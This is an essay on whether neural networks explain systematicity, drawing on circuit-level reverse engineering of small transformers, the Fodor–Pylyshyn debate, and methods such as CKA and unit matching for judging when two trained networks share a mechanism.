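John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough for a general conclusion when in other cases thousands are not. A chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample expects the next sample of that substance to melt at the same temperature. She already knows that pure samples of a substance have the same melting point, so she needs only one measurement to find it. Someone who has seen a thousand white swans should be less confident about the colour of the next one, because birds of one species can vary in colour.

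Biologists are often in the chemist's position, because animals of one species have common ancestors and similar genomes, and those in which a vital mechanism fails tend to die. Suppose a biologist is 90% sure before a dissection that all members of a species share a mechanism, whatever it turns out to be. Unless the result makes this less likely, she can then be about 90% sure that the next animal has the mechanism she found. Almost all of that confidence comes from what she knew before the dissection. Even anatomy has exceptions, since roughly one person in 10,000 has internal organs arranged as a mirror image of the usual layout.

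Networks trained with the same recipe resemble members of a species in some respects. They have the same layout, learning rule and training data, and training pushes all of them towards a low loss. If only one mechanism could achieve a low loss, training would tend to produce that mechanism in every network, much as natural selection keeps a mechanism similar across squid. But each run normally starts from new random weights, so the networks have no common ancestor.

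The BERT copies did have one, but they still treated swapped sentences very differently. A researcher who had examined the internals of just one copy and generalised would have been wrong about many of the others. The biological reply is therefore right about the method, but researchers would need background knowledge about networks comparable to what biologists have about species, and much of it would have to come from comparing many networks.

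### From a mechanism to a recipe

A simple formula separates what one network can reveal from what takes many. Let S mean that a network behaves systematically, R that it comes from a certain recipe, and C<sub>1</sub>, C<sub>2</sub> and so on that it has one or another of the possible mechanisms. Every network has exactly one of these, so the list has to include lookup tables and unreliable shortcuts. Then

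P(S|R) = Σ<sub>i</sub> P(S|C<sub>i</sub>) · P(C<sub>i</sub>|R).

The probability that the recipe yields a systematic network is a sum over all mechanisms. Each term is the probability that the recipe produces the mechanism times the probability that a network with that mechanism is systematic. This assumes that once we know a network's mechanism, also knowing the recipe doesn't change the probability that the network is systematic.

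Invented numbers show how much the result depends on the last term. Suppose that 98% of networks with a circuit that binds names to roles are systematic, as are 30% of those with a certain shortcut and 5% of those that have memorised a list. If one recipe produces these mechanisms in 60%, 30% and 10% of runs, about 68% of its networks are systematic (0.588 + 0.09 + 0.005). If another recipe produces them in 10%, 30% and 60% of runs, about 22% are (0.098 + 0.09 + 0.03). The binding circuit works equally well in both cases, so a researcher could understand it perfectly without knowing which recipe the engineer had used.

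Reverse engineering provides evidence about P(S|C) because it can show why a network with the binding circuit gets both sentences right and where it might still fail. Estimating P(C|R) requires examining more networks trained with the same recipe.

A standard calculation, illustrated here with figures that don't come from any study, gives an idea of how many networks are needed. Suppose researchers train n networks independently and find mechanism C in all of them. If the recipe produces C with probability p, the chance of this result is p<sup>n</sup>. The one-sided 95% lower bound on p is the value at which this chance is exactly 5%, which is 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. The bound is 0.05 for one network, 0.55 for five, and 0.94 for 50. To reach 0.99, researchers would need to find C in all of 299 networks. One exception among 50 would lower the bound from 0.94 to 0.91.

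At this level of confidence, one network therefore rules out only recipes that produce the mechanism less than 5% of the time. This result is much weaker than the biologist's 90% because the calculation uses no background knowledge.

The networks also have to be independent samples from the recipe in question. The 100 BERT copies are 100 samples of McCoy and colleagues' further training, but only one sample of BERT's original training. Even 299 networks trained on the same data would be evidence about only one recipe, not the whole architecture class.

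There is another difficulty if researchers choose a network because it behaves systematically. This is a natural choice, since a network that fails the task has no successful mechanism to trace. But what they find then only bears on P(C|S,R), the probability that a network has the mechanism given that it is systematic and comes from the recipe. By Bayes' theorem,

P(C|S,R) = P(S|C) · P(C|R) / P(S|R).

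With the second invented recipe, the binding circuit occurs in 10% of all networks but in 0.098/0.218, or about 45%, of the systematic ones. If only the binding circuit could make a network systematic, researchers who examined 50 systematic networks would find it in all 50, even if training produced it in one run out of a thousand. To avoid overestimating how often training produces the circuit, they need to keep count of the networks they trained and set aside.

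### Whether a trained network is a theory

Psychologists had a related debate in the 1990s, when many used small trained networks as models of human abilities. In *Networks and Theories* (1991), Michael McCloskey argued that a connectionist network is neither a theory nor a simulation of one, although it may help researchers develop a theory. A network that reproduces how people read words, for example, does not come with an explanation of why it does so.

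Mark Seidenberg's *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory* (1993) argued that connectionism can do more than implement existing theories. It also supplies a few general principles that apply in many domains, and theories based on them can be explanatory and not just descriptive. Seidenberg and James McClelland had built a network that learned to pronounce written words. It used a single process for regular words such as "mint", exceptions such as "pint" and invented words, and it had no stored entry for any word. Seidenberg wanted to explain the network's behaviour by combining the general principles with conditions specific to reading. Such an explanation would cover a pattern across networks, because the principles hold for all of them. It is difficult, however, to show that the behaviour follows from the principles and not from the particular weights that one training run produced.

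Christopher Green reopened the dispute in a 1998 article in *Psycoloquy*. *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing* (Goldsmith, 1998) summarises his case before answering it. Green treated every unit and connection in a network as a theoretical entity. He objected that there are far too many of them, that most are optional, and that it is generally impossible to work out how they produce the behaviour. He concluded that such networks are serious theories of cognition only if they are literal models of the brain.

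Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, illustrates the complaint with a network he trained. It learned 80% of the standard transformations of propositional logic and then got the remaining 20% right without further training. The Logic Theorist, an early symbolic program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, has an identifiable part that turns "if p then q" into "not p, or q". Green says his network has no such part. He also imagines a historian who trains a network on the circumstances of past uprisings until it gives the correct outcome for each. Given the conditions in France just before the revolution, the network "predicts" the fall of the government, but the historian learns nothing from it about why revolutions happen.

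Goldsmith answers that scientists, not models, put forward theories. Researchers often treat networks as experimental subjects and try to work out which of their properties matter. His example is a study by David Plaut and Tim Shallice of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder caused by brain damage. Patients make errors of meaning, such as reading "cat" as "dog", and visual errors, such as "cat" as "cot". An earlier network by Hinton and Shallice had produced the same mixture of errors when damaged. Plaut and Shallice varied the task definition, network layout, training procedure and evaluation method, and the mixture of errors hardly changed. All the versions had learned to represent word meanings as attractors, stable patterns of activity that the network settles into from similar starting points. Plaut and Shallice concluded that these attractors were responsible for the mixture of errors.

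Plaut and Shallice asked why the pattern holds across networks, and they answered by varying the networks, much as Batterman's view would suggest. Their evidence covers several layouts and training procedures, so in one respect it is better than 50 runs of a single setup would have been. But they identified what the networks had in common without fully explaining why training produced it in all of them.

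McClelland (2009), in *The Place of Modeling in Cognitive Science*, describes how a model can sometimes support a general conclusion without comparing cases. He analysed a model in which information passes gradually from stage to stage, and found that changes to the speed of two stages generally have additive effects on reaction time. Additive effects in an experiment are therefore not evidence that the mind completes one stage of processing before it starts the next, although psychologists used to treat them as proof of this. The result followed from properties McClelland had specified, such as activity flowing only forward, and not from weights that a training run happened to produce. He also warns that a good fit to the data never shows that a model is the true explanation.

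Green's claim that networks are uninterpretable is now hard to defend. Tang and colleagues, for example, traced how particular attention heads in their small transformer pass on a symbol's position. But his complaint that most of the units and connections are optional remains. If training with another random seed would have produced a different circuit, the details of this one are optional in exactly the sense that worried him.

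### Understanding the recipe instead of the weights

Lillicrap and Kording (2019) argue in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that, for now, we best understand networks through their layout, learning rule and loss. This position would make most reverse engineering irrelevant. A programmer can write less than 100 lines of code to define a network that learns to recognise objects, and researchers understand this code and can teach it to students. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can say how they distinguish a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists likewise study how brains develop and learn.

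Lillicrap and Kording's main argument concerns compression. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to play without losing. Nobody knows a comparably short set of rules for Go. Networks that classify photographs are hard to shrink below about 100,000 parameters, and people can't understand even the smaller versions. Lillicrap and Kording think this is because the world is complicated. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. No short formula yields such facts, so a network that has learned them must store them in its parameters.

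They also reject the analogy with physics. A few variables, such as temperature and pressure, are enough to describe a gas because its atoms are all alike and have only a short memory. Each cell in a brain may be unique, with a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. If they are right, we should not expect to explain everything a trained network does the way physicists explain phase transitions, with an account that leaves out nearly all the details.

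But Lillicrap and Kording's argument is about whole networks, and systematicity may be one of the parts that can be compressed. Each fact about balloons has to be learned separately, whereas a single rule is enough to track who loves whom for any number of names, as in Goodale and Mascarenhas's toy language. A network could therefore contain both a huge, unreadable store of facts and a fairly simple circuit for binding names to roles. Lillicrap and Kording allow that good models are possible where the world is simple, and that someone may eventually find a compact way to describe trained networks.

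Some networks seem to become simpler as they learn. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses "grokking", in which a network at first seems only to memorise its training examples, then, after much more training, suddenly begins to answer new ones correctly. Measures of the network's internal complexity typically fall during this change, as if it had replaced a long list with something shorter. Much of this work uses small networks on artificial tasks, so it is weak evidence about networks that must store facts about the world, but it does show that a trained network can be much easier to describe than its number of weights suggests.

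Knowing how a network was built and trained also leaves a great deal unexplained. *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015) treats it as an open question what it would mean to understand an artificial network, even when researchers know every connection, the activity of every unit, the learning rule and all the training examples. Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a network trained to match images with text, which classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label with the word "phone" on it. Researchers could explain this only after they found units in the trained network that respond both to images of a thing and to its written name.

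Lillicrap and Kording have a good reason to start from the training recipe: all the networks it produces share it, so one explanation could cover them all. But in the chaos game, the rules explain the figure only with the help of a theorem that connects the two. Engineers understand training code well enough to write and change it, but that understanding did not allow anyone to predict which BERT copies would fail on swapped sentences.

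Lillicrap and Kording also say that the training data cannot be compressed or communicated, and they exclude the data from what we can hope to understand. Systematicity may depend on the data. Someone who knew only the layout, the learning rule and the loss could not tell whether a network had learned from ordinary English or from texts in which Mary never loves anyone.

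## What reverse engineering one systematic network shows

The small transformer that Tang and colleagues reverse engineered is a good test of how much studying a single network can explain. Its task resembles the case of John and Mary, and they traced, attention head by attention head, how it gets from question to answer.

### A network that applies invented rules

Each problem, or episode, consists of a question and the definitions needed to answer it. Some definitions give a symbol a colour, such as "A = red". Others show by example what a function does. If A is red and B is blue, "A S B = blue red" shows that S reverses the order of the two colours. The network should then answer "red blue" when given "B S A". This is much like going from "John loves Mary" to "Mary loves John", with S in place of the verb.

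There are nine symbols and six colours, and the symbols' meanings change between episodes. A symbol that stands for red in one episode may stand for pink or a function in another. Each episode defines three or four colours and two to four functions, and a function returns at most five colours. The network's weights stay fixed while it answers, so it has to take the meanings from the episode.

The transformer has an encoder that reads the whole episode and a decoder that then writes the answer one colour at a time, using attention to retrieve information from the encoder's output. Each has two layers with eight attention heads per layer. Tang and colleagues trained the network on 10,000 randomly generated episodes for 50 epochs, or full passes through the set. It then reached 98% accuracy on 2,000 held-out episodes.

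How to interpret the 98% depends on how new those episodes were. According to the main text, a test episode could reuse definitions from the training set but never the same combination of them, whereas according to the appendix, no definitions overlapped. The main text is more plausible, because nine symbols and six colours allow only 54 pairings, and 10,000 random episodes would use each of them many times. Each symbol had probably also appeared in every position of a question during training. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* uses a scale of Hadley's on which this would be weak systematicity, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar words in familiar positions. Strong systematicity requires handling words in positions they never occupied during training.

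### Five steps from question to answer

Suppose the question is "B S A" and the definitions are "A = red", "B = blue" and "A S B = blue red". B is first and A is third in the question, while A is first and B is third in the example that defines the function S. The network answers by copying these position numbers from one token to another and then matching them.

1. In the encoder's first layer, the "question-broadcast head" makes each symbol in the definitions attend to its copy in the question and take over that copy's place. The A in "A = red" now carries a 3, and the B in "B = blue" carries a 1.
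2. In the second layer, the "primitive-pairing head" passes these numbers on to the colours. The red in "A = red" now carries a 3, and the blue in "B = blue" carries a 1.
3. Two "retrieval heads", also in the second layer, deal with the function's example. Each colour to the right of the equals sign attends to its symbol on the left and to the function symbol S. This tells the network which place the colour came from. In "A S B = blue red", blue came from third place and red from first.
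4. In the decoder's first layer, the "scanner head" looks up the first colour to the right of the equals sign, which is blue, and copies its 3.
5. In the decoder's second layer, the "output head" looks for a colour definition that carries a 3. It finds "A = red", so the first colour of the answer is red.

The decoder then repeats the last two steps. The second colour in the example is red, which came from first place, so the output head attends to the colour definition that carries a 1. That definition is "B = blue", so the answer is "red blue".

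One can write the whole procedure as a formula. Let r(k) be the place from which the kth colour in the example came, s(i) the symbol in place i of the question, and c(x) the colour of symbol x. The kth colour of the answer is then

c(s(r(k))).

Here r(1) = 3, s(3) = A and c(A) = red. The output head's queries encode r(k), and its keys encode the place of each colour's symbol in the question. The head attends most strongly where the two match. The formula does not depend on which symbols or colours the episode uses.

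### Testing the circuit

Tang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the answer. They first measured how much each decoder head adds directly to the score of the correct colour, and the output head added the most. For each of the first three colours of an answer, this head attends most to the colour that comes next in more than 90% of cases. From the fourth colour on, two other heads partly compensate for it.

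Tang and colleagues then looked for the heads that supply the output head's keys and queries. Path patching, which keeps one candidate head at a time, identified the main suppliers of the keys but not of the queries, because several heads each contribute part of the information in the queries. For the queries, the team instead ablated one head at a time to see which were necessary. The place numbers still reached the queries when the two retrieval heads were the only ones left in the encoder, and ablating either of these heads disrupted the numbers. The team infers that the network compares the symbol's position with the function's, but did not trace how.

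The most convincing test exchanged the position information of A and B in the question-broadcast head and left everything else alone, including the output head's queries. If the description of the circuit is right, red should now carry a 1 and blue a 3, so an output head querying for a 3 should attend to blue instead of red, and it did. Many kinds of damage could have disturbed the head's attention, but the description correctly predicted where the attention would go.

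The swap moved the output head's attention, but Tang and colleagues say they have not shown a complete change in the network's answers. Several heads do similar jobs, and a complete change would require altering all of them together. Tang and colleagues also say that the analysis took a great deal of manual work and that it is an open question whether larger models contain similar circuits. They describe the circuit in a single trained network and report no second training run.

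### What the circuit explains

The circuit explains why this network can handle "B S A" if it can handle "A S B". It uses the same heads for both, and only the place numbers differ. Disabling the scanner head and its substitutes should therefore damage both abilities, whereas one could delete either entry in a lookup table and keep the other. So the circuit comes close to meeting McLaughlin's requirement that the architecture itself link the two abilities. On the mechanism reading of Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand, Tang and colleagues have explained most of what needs explaining about this network.

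The circuit also suggests where the network might fail. The scanner head moves one place along the example for each colour of the answer. No training example had more than five colours, so there is no particular reason to expect the head to find the sixth place. Someone who knew only the test score could not have predicted this, because the test episodes had the same limit.

The circuit does not explain why training produced it. The task suggests part of the reason. Meanings change with every episode, so a network that had learned that A is red would usually be wrong, and training favours any method that reads the meanings off the definitions. But this can be worked out from the task alone, without examining the network, and it is equally true of circuits other than the one Tang and colleagues found. Another network might, for example, compare the question with the example symbol by symbol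 and never compute a place number.

It is also unknown whether another training run would produce the same circuit, or even a systematic network. In terms of the previous section's formula, Tang and colleagues have good evidence that a network with this mechanism is systematic, but hardly any about how often their recipe produces the mechanism.

### A similar network that fails

In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Brenden Lake, who also worked on the circuit, and Marco Baroni claimed to have met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. They trained a standard transformer on many small artificial languages, one per episode, a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. Made-up words stand for coloured discs or for functions such as "thrice", which repeats a disc three times. One word appears in the examples only by itself, and the network must then combine it with functions. Lake and Baroni reported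 that one version of the network was perfectly systematic.

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested that version further. They kept the examples, generated 100 new queries and tried each query with every assignment of words to colours. The network answered 51 correctly under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none.

One of the harder queries, with its made-up words translated, has the form "red surround blue after blue thrice". "Red surround blue" means red, blue, red, and "after" puts what follows it first, so the answer is three blues followed by red, blue, red. The network was right in 1,993 of 4,320 cases (46%), although it could handle "blue surround blue after blue thrice". Its accuracy also depended on which colour had appeared only by itself, ranging from 16% for yellow to 62% for green. At Lake's suggestion, Goodale and Mascarenhas shuffled the order of the examples, which raised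 overall accuracy to 64%. The query is ambiguous, and accepting a second reading as well raises accuracy from 46% to 70% in the original order and from 64% to 86% with shuffling.

The network also failed on repetition rules outside its training range, in which functions always returned between two and eight discs. It could not learn to repeat a disc nine times, or just once. Outside this range, it failed even when it only had to copy the answer from the examples. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (Woydt, Wüst and colleagues, 2025) reports other failures in a different version of Lake and Baroni's network. Its accuracy in the three worst test episodes was between 41% and 54%, and in one of them it kept treating a word for "twice" as "thrice".

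Tang and colleagues' network, like Lake and Baroni's, is an encoder-decoder transformer trained on episodes of symbols and colours. Its circuit justifies the hypothesis, though not the conclusion, that Lake and Baroni's network also matches places in the query with places in an example. This would explain the failure to repeat a disc nine times, because a scanner head trained on at most eight discs would never have had to find a ninth. It wouldn't explain why the network can't repeat a disc once, and the five steps don't include a way to decide when to stop.

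The effect of colour is even harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A mechanism that only matched places would work as well for yellow as for green, so Lake and Baroni's network must either do something else or match places unreliably. The harder queries also require applying one function to the result of another. The circuit has no step for that, so even if both networks had the same five steps, we would know only part of how Lake and Baroni's works.

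Goodale and Mascarenhas's results also don't show that Tang and colleagues' network has trouble with yellow, since that network had different training data and simpler questions. One would have to run similar tests on it to find out. To learn how Lake and Baroni's network works, one would have to trace the steps inside it.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also trained new networks. One trained on a fresh dataset with the original distribution of lengths showed the same limits, so they are probably not an accident of one training run. A network trained without rules of length four could not reliably apply them, even though it had seen shorter and longer ones. Another, trained with all lengths from two to eight equally common, struggled to generalise at all. These experiments involved no reverse engineering. They show that the length of the training examples affects which rules a network can learn,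 which examining a single circuit could not have shown.

Woydt and colleagues agree that a training method would count against Fodor and Pylyshyn only if it reliably produced systematic networks, and they argue that Lake and Baroni's method has not yet done this.

### The charge of mere implementation

Even if a training method reliably produced circuits like the one Tang and colleagues found, Fodor and Pylyshyn would still have a reply. They had no objection in principle to connectionism as a theory of how brains implement a classical architecture. But if networks only implement such an architecture, their internal states are "irrelevant for psychological theory", in words that Woydt and colleagues quote. Similarly, someone who wants to know why a program lists names in alphabetical order doesn't need to study transistors.

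Tang and colleagues' circuit fits this reply fairly well. Its processes respond to how parts are arranged, as they do on the classical view. The symbols of "B S A" have separate positions, and the output head searches for a place number regardless of which colour goes with it. The formula c(s(r(k))) is in effect a small program with variables, and Tang and colleagues write out a longer version as pseudocode. If the network works this way, the explanation of its systematicity is largely classical.

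But the network may only approximate the program. It is wrong in about 2% of test episodes, several heads share the work, and the places may not extend beyond those it needed in training. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) reports something similar across a wide range of models. After a linear transformation, their representations take the form of tensor products of the kind Smolensky designed by hand. The paper concludes that an account of how such networks work can't leave out symbols, though some connectionists had hoped it could. It also concludes that the networks don't simply implement symbol systems, because the match is only approximate.

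Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, reply to the charge differently. They accept that connectionism is a theory of implementation but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. That would follow only if the cognitive level were autonomous, meaning that one could explain thinking without mentioning what implements it.

Chater and Oaksford describe a program that adds two numbers by repeatedly taking 1 from the second and adding it to the first. The program always gives the right answer, but it takes a million steps to add a million and a million. Most people can do that sum in under a second, and by one estimate the brain has time for only about 100 successive steps in a second. The speed of neurons is therefore evidence about which program people use. Fodor and Pylyshyn had answered that the limit rules out only the absurd idea that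 brains implement programs the way electronic computers do. Chater and Oaksford reply that even a limit 10 or 100 times higher would exclude many programs.

Implementation can also affect what a system infers. In an example Chater and Oaksford take from Hinton and his colleagues, a network represents chimpanzees and gorillas by similar patterns of activity. When it learns that chimpanzees like onions, the change in its weights also makes it more likely to infer that gorillas like them. A classical theory could add a rule for this inference, but the network needs none because the inference follows from how it stores information.

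A failure in Lake and Baroni's network illustrates the same point. The network does worse with "yellow" than with "green", and rules for "surround" and "after" don't explain why. Explaining it would require studying the network's vectors and weights, or its training. A defender of Fodor and Pylyshyn could call this a failure of performance in a system whose underlying competence is systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept that people can have such failures (someone with bad memories of a man called Bill might stumble over a sentence about him), but they see no independent evidence that the network has a systematic competence. Circuit analysis is one way to look for that evidence.

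*Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) argues that symbols are useful for describing the problem a system solves, while neural networks give an increasingly complete account of the representations and processes it uses to solve it. These are the computational and algorithmic levels of explanation, which the paper takes from the vision scientist David Marr. Systematic behaviour used to be evidence that people think in symbols, but the paper argues that it no longer settles whether they do, since networks now behave in similar ways.

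Griffiths and colleagues recognise that this division works less well once researchers find symbol-like processing inside a network. They say that understanding how networks implement symbolic systems could provide evidence for symbols at the algorithmic level, and that we need a theory of when one system implements another. Tang and colleagues' circuit seems to be the right kind of evidence, at least for one small network. Griffiths and colleagues also warn that circuits are often brittle. One well-known circuit, which identifies who receives something in a sentence, fails when the wording changes slightly.

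Finding symbol-like parts in a network also doesn't show that the network uses them. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* describes a transformer whose activity researchers could decode to recover the hidden variables behind its task. The network still failed on new combinations because it didn't use this information to answer them. Tang and colleagues have better evidence, because swapping the place numbers changed where the output head attended.

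The same survey points out that a network that behaved systematically without systematic representations would overcome Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge. The more closely a reverse-engineered circuit resembles a classical program, the better it explains the network's systematicity, but the less it threatens their claim that systematicity needs classical structure.

Which theory deserves credit depends on what one wants explained. Classical theorists can fairly claim the explanation of why this network treats "B S A" like "A S B", since it involves parts, their places and an operation that applies to any of them. But explaining why the network has this mechanism at all requires an account of its training, which the classical description doesn't cover. Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand for an account of how nature produces only systematic minds is closer to this second question, so calling the network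 an implementation doesn't answer it.

### Following a mechanism through training

Chater and Oaksford complain that Fodor and Pylyshyn left out the most persuasive attraction of connectionist systems, which is that they can learn instead of being wired by hand. Researchers can now study this learning by saving copies of a network during training and examining each one. Wu, Geiger and Millière did this in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025), with a transformer that learned to follow chains of variables.

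The network reads short programs with lines such as "k = 2", "j = k" and "w = j", and must output the value of w, which is 2. Each program has 16 such lines and a query. The chain that leads to the answer has up to four steps, and the other chains are distractions. The network is a transformer with 12 layers and 37.8 million parameters, trained on 450,000 programs.

For the first 800 steps of training, the network learned only that the answer is a number, and about 12% of its answers were correct. Accuracy then jumped to 56% and stayed there for thousands of steps. During this period, the network mostly gave the number in the first line, or the number in the second line if there was one. This often worked because Wu and colleagues favoured long chains when they generated the programs, and long chains tend to start near the top. Much later, accuracy jumped again and eventually passed 99.9%,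 wherever the answer was and however long the chain.

To find out how the finished network does this, Wu and colleagues patched in activity from runs in which the chain started with a different number. In most programs, certain attention heads moved the number along the chain from one line to the next. Wu and colleagues compare this to a program looking up a value by its address in a computer's memory. They also found separate groups of directions in the residual stream for numbers and for variable names. Swapping only the activity along these directions produced the intended change in 92% of cases for numbers and 87% for names.

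The network kept its early shortcut throughout training. When the answer was in the first line and the chain had at least two steps, the network mostly moved the number straight to the end of the program instead of passing it along the chain. The systematic mechanism overrode the shortcut only when it would have been wrong. So a network with almost perfect scores used different processes depending on where the answer was. A classical program for this task would follow the chain every time, which is another reason to doubt that such networks simply implement classical programs.

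Someone who examined only the finished network could have discovered both routes, but might not have understood why it has a special route for the first line. During training, the network learned this shortcut first because it worked on many of the training programs, and then built the general mechanism on top of it. This history connects a feature of the circuit to a feature of the training data, the kind of connection required under the developmental reading of Fodor and Pylyshyn's demand. An experiment could test this explanation by having the generator place the starting numbers evenly throughout the programs. The shortcut should then be much weaker or never appear.

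The findings also depend heavily on when training stops. A researcher who analyzed this network after 10,000 steps would have found only the shortcuts and might have concluded that transformers trained this way don't learn to follow chains. With the same seed, layout and data, the network later scored over 99.9%.

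## When two networks count as having the same mechanism

To measure how often a training recipe produces a mechanism, researchers need a rule for deciding when two networks have the same one. The strictest rule requires identical weights, which two seeds practically never produce, so almost every network would have its own mechanism. On the loosest rule, any two networks that give the same answers share a mechanism, even if one of them has memorised a list of those answers. Researchers have proposed several rules between these extremes, and they can give different results for the same pair of networks.

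### The universality hypothesis

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about neural networks in *Zoom In*, and called them speculative. The first is that features, such as a curve or a floppy ear, are the basic units of a network and correspond to directions in a layer's activity. The second is that weights connect features into circuits. The third is the universality hypothesis: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks."

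They found two kinds of units in four image classifiers with different layouts. One kind responds to curves. The other responds when one side of a small region has fine detail and the other side is smooth, which often happens at the edge of an object. They described this evidence as anecdotal and left open whether such simple visual features are the exception or the rule. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah put the claim more strongly, saying that networks with different layouts learn "literally" the same weights between the same neurons. Two networks have no neurons in common, so he presumably meant neurons that do the same job.

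Olah and colleagues compare the study of circuits to cell biology. If every species had cells with entirely different parts, biologists would probably study the cells of only a few important species. They say that if universality is mostly false, interpretability researchers would similarly have to focus on a handful of important models and hope they stop changing every year.

The hypothesis doesn't specify what the networks share, which networks share it, or how to test whether it is the same. They could share features, circuits, an algorithm or the geometry of their internal states. The networks could differ only in their seed, or also in size, layout or training data. The word "analogous" doesn't define a test of sameness. Someone could accept that ten networks that differ only in their seed learn the same features, as judged by correlation, but deny that networks with different training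 data learn the same circuits, as judged by intervention. A claim about a whole architecture class would have to cover different training data as well as different seeds.

A pattern can also recur inside a single network. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread calls such a pattern a motif and uses "universality" only for patterns that recur across networks.

Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda distinguish two strengths of the universality hypothesis in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), a study of small networks trained on mathematical operations. Under strong universality, every network trained on similar tasks learns the same circuits. Under weak universality, the circuits all come from one family that researchers can describe, but chance determines which members each network learns. A researcher who has traced one network therefore knows what the next one contains if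 strong universality holds, but has only a list of candidates to check if weak universality is all that holds.

### Matching units one by one

*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) asked whether networks trained from different random weights learn the same features. The researchers trained four image classifiers with the same layout, each of which labelled between 58.6% and 58.9% of test photographs correctly. They recorded how strongly each unit responded to the same photographs, and correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another. They had to search for each unit's partner because the order of units in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two units along with all their connections doesn't change the network's behaviour.

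In the first layer, some units had a correlation near 1 with a unit in the other network, while for others the best match had a correlation of only about 0.3. When Li and colleagues allowed each unit to be matched only once, some of the matches became much worse. They suggest that one network might use six units to represent faces where the other uses five, leaving one unit without a match. Groups of units in different networks tended to cover the same range of patterns, but the individual units divided that range differently.

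A high correlation doesn't guarantee that two units detect the same thing. Olah and colleagues point out that a unit for fur texture and a unit for dogs' bodies would both respond to photographs of dogs. They think a proper test would first establish what several features are, then show that the same features appear in many networks with the same pattern of weights between them.

Matching units can also miss a real similarity. For example, suppose two tiny networks each read "John loves Mary" or one of the three other sentences that the two names allow, and output who is loved. Let x be +1 if the first name is John and −1 if it is Mary, and let y be the same for the second name. The plain network has one unit for x and one for y, and its answer is y. The rotated network has one unit for (x + y)/√2 and another for (x − y)/√2. It subtracts the second unit from the first and divides by √2, which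 also gives y. Over the four sentences, every correlation between a unit of one network and a unit of the other is 0.71 in size, so no unit has a close match in the other network. Yet both networks hold the same information and recover the answer from it in essentially the same way.

### Comparing distances between states

Philosophers argued about a version of this problem before interpretability research existed. Paul Churchland proposed that what a state of a network represents depends on its position in a space with one dimension for each unit. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in *Holism* (1992) that positions are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions. Since no two brains have the same neurons and connections, Churchland's theory seemed to imply that no two people share a concept. The objection also matters for systematicity, because the claim that everyone who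 can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John assumes that different people can have the same thoughts.

In *Content and cluster analysis* (2000), Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell compared networks by the distances between their states instead of the states' positions. They trained networks to sort colour samples into categories such as red and green. The networks differed in how the input encoded the colours and in the number of hidden units, which lie between input and output. For each network, Laakso and Cottrell measured the distance between the hidden units' activity for every pair of samples, then correlated these distances with another network's. A network with three hidden units and one with ten have no dimensions in common, but they can be compared this way because distances between the same samples can be measured in both. Even networks with different encodings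 and numbers of hidden units had similar patterns of distances.

Churchland used earlier results from this work in a 1998 reply to Fodor and Lepore. On his revised view, two networks share concepts if the points representing things form the same shape, even if their axes differ. Similarly, two maps of a country can agree when one has north at the top and the other has east.

Comparing the shapes formed by networks' states answers the objection that differently wired networks can't be compared, but shape alone doesn't determine what each point stands for. In the plain network, for example, swapping John and Mary in every sentence leaves all the distances between sentences unchanged. Laakso and Cottrell avoid this ambiguity by comparing the states that the same inputs produce, so their test depends on how the networks are linked to the outside world as well as on shape.

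Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, is a widely used modern test of the same kind. A researcher runs the same inputs through both networks and writes each network's activity as a matrix, R or R′, with a row for each input and a column for each unit. She shifts every column so that it averages zero. The linear version of CKA, as Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, give it, is

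CKA(R, R′) = ‖R′<sup>T</sup>R‖² / (‖R<sup>T</sup>R‖ · ‖R′<sup>T</sup>R′‖).

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The numerator measures how strongly the units of one network vary together with those of the other, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. Rotating, reflecting, shifting, or uniformly enlarging either network's space doesn't change the score, so the plain and rotated networks score exactly 1.

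CKA can also hide differences that matter, because it gives most weight to whatever varies most. Suppose two language models represent the topic of a sentence identically, but their directions for who is loved are completely unrelated. Suppose also that activity in both models varies ten times as widely along the topic direction as along the direction for who is loved. If the variance is 1 for the loved person, it is 100 for the topic, so CKA is 100²/(100² + 1²), or 0.9999. A researcher who saw only this score would conclude that the models were practically identical.

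Klabunde and colleagues found a case in which similar representations did not produce similar behaviour. They studied image classifiers trained to withstand small, deliberately misleading changes to a picture. Earlier work had suggested that such networks all end up alike. On a large collection of photographs, stronger training of this kind made the networks' late representations more alike, by CKA and three other measures, but the networks agreed less often about what an ordinary photograph showed. Klabunde and colleagues traced the disagreement to the final layer, which turns the representation into a label, and found that retraining this layer made the predictions more alike. On two smaller collections, most of the measures showed no clear increase in the similarity of the representations.

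### Sameness up to rotation

A stricter test is whether a single rotation maps the states of one network onto the corresponding states of the other. The Procrustes method finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimizes ‖RQ − R′‖, where R and R′ are the matrices of the two networks' states. Allowing a rotation makes sense for transformers because heads and MLP layers use learned matrices to read from the residual stream and write to it. Rotating the stream and adjusting all these matrices to compensate leaves the network's output essentially the same, so the choice of axes is arbitrary.

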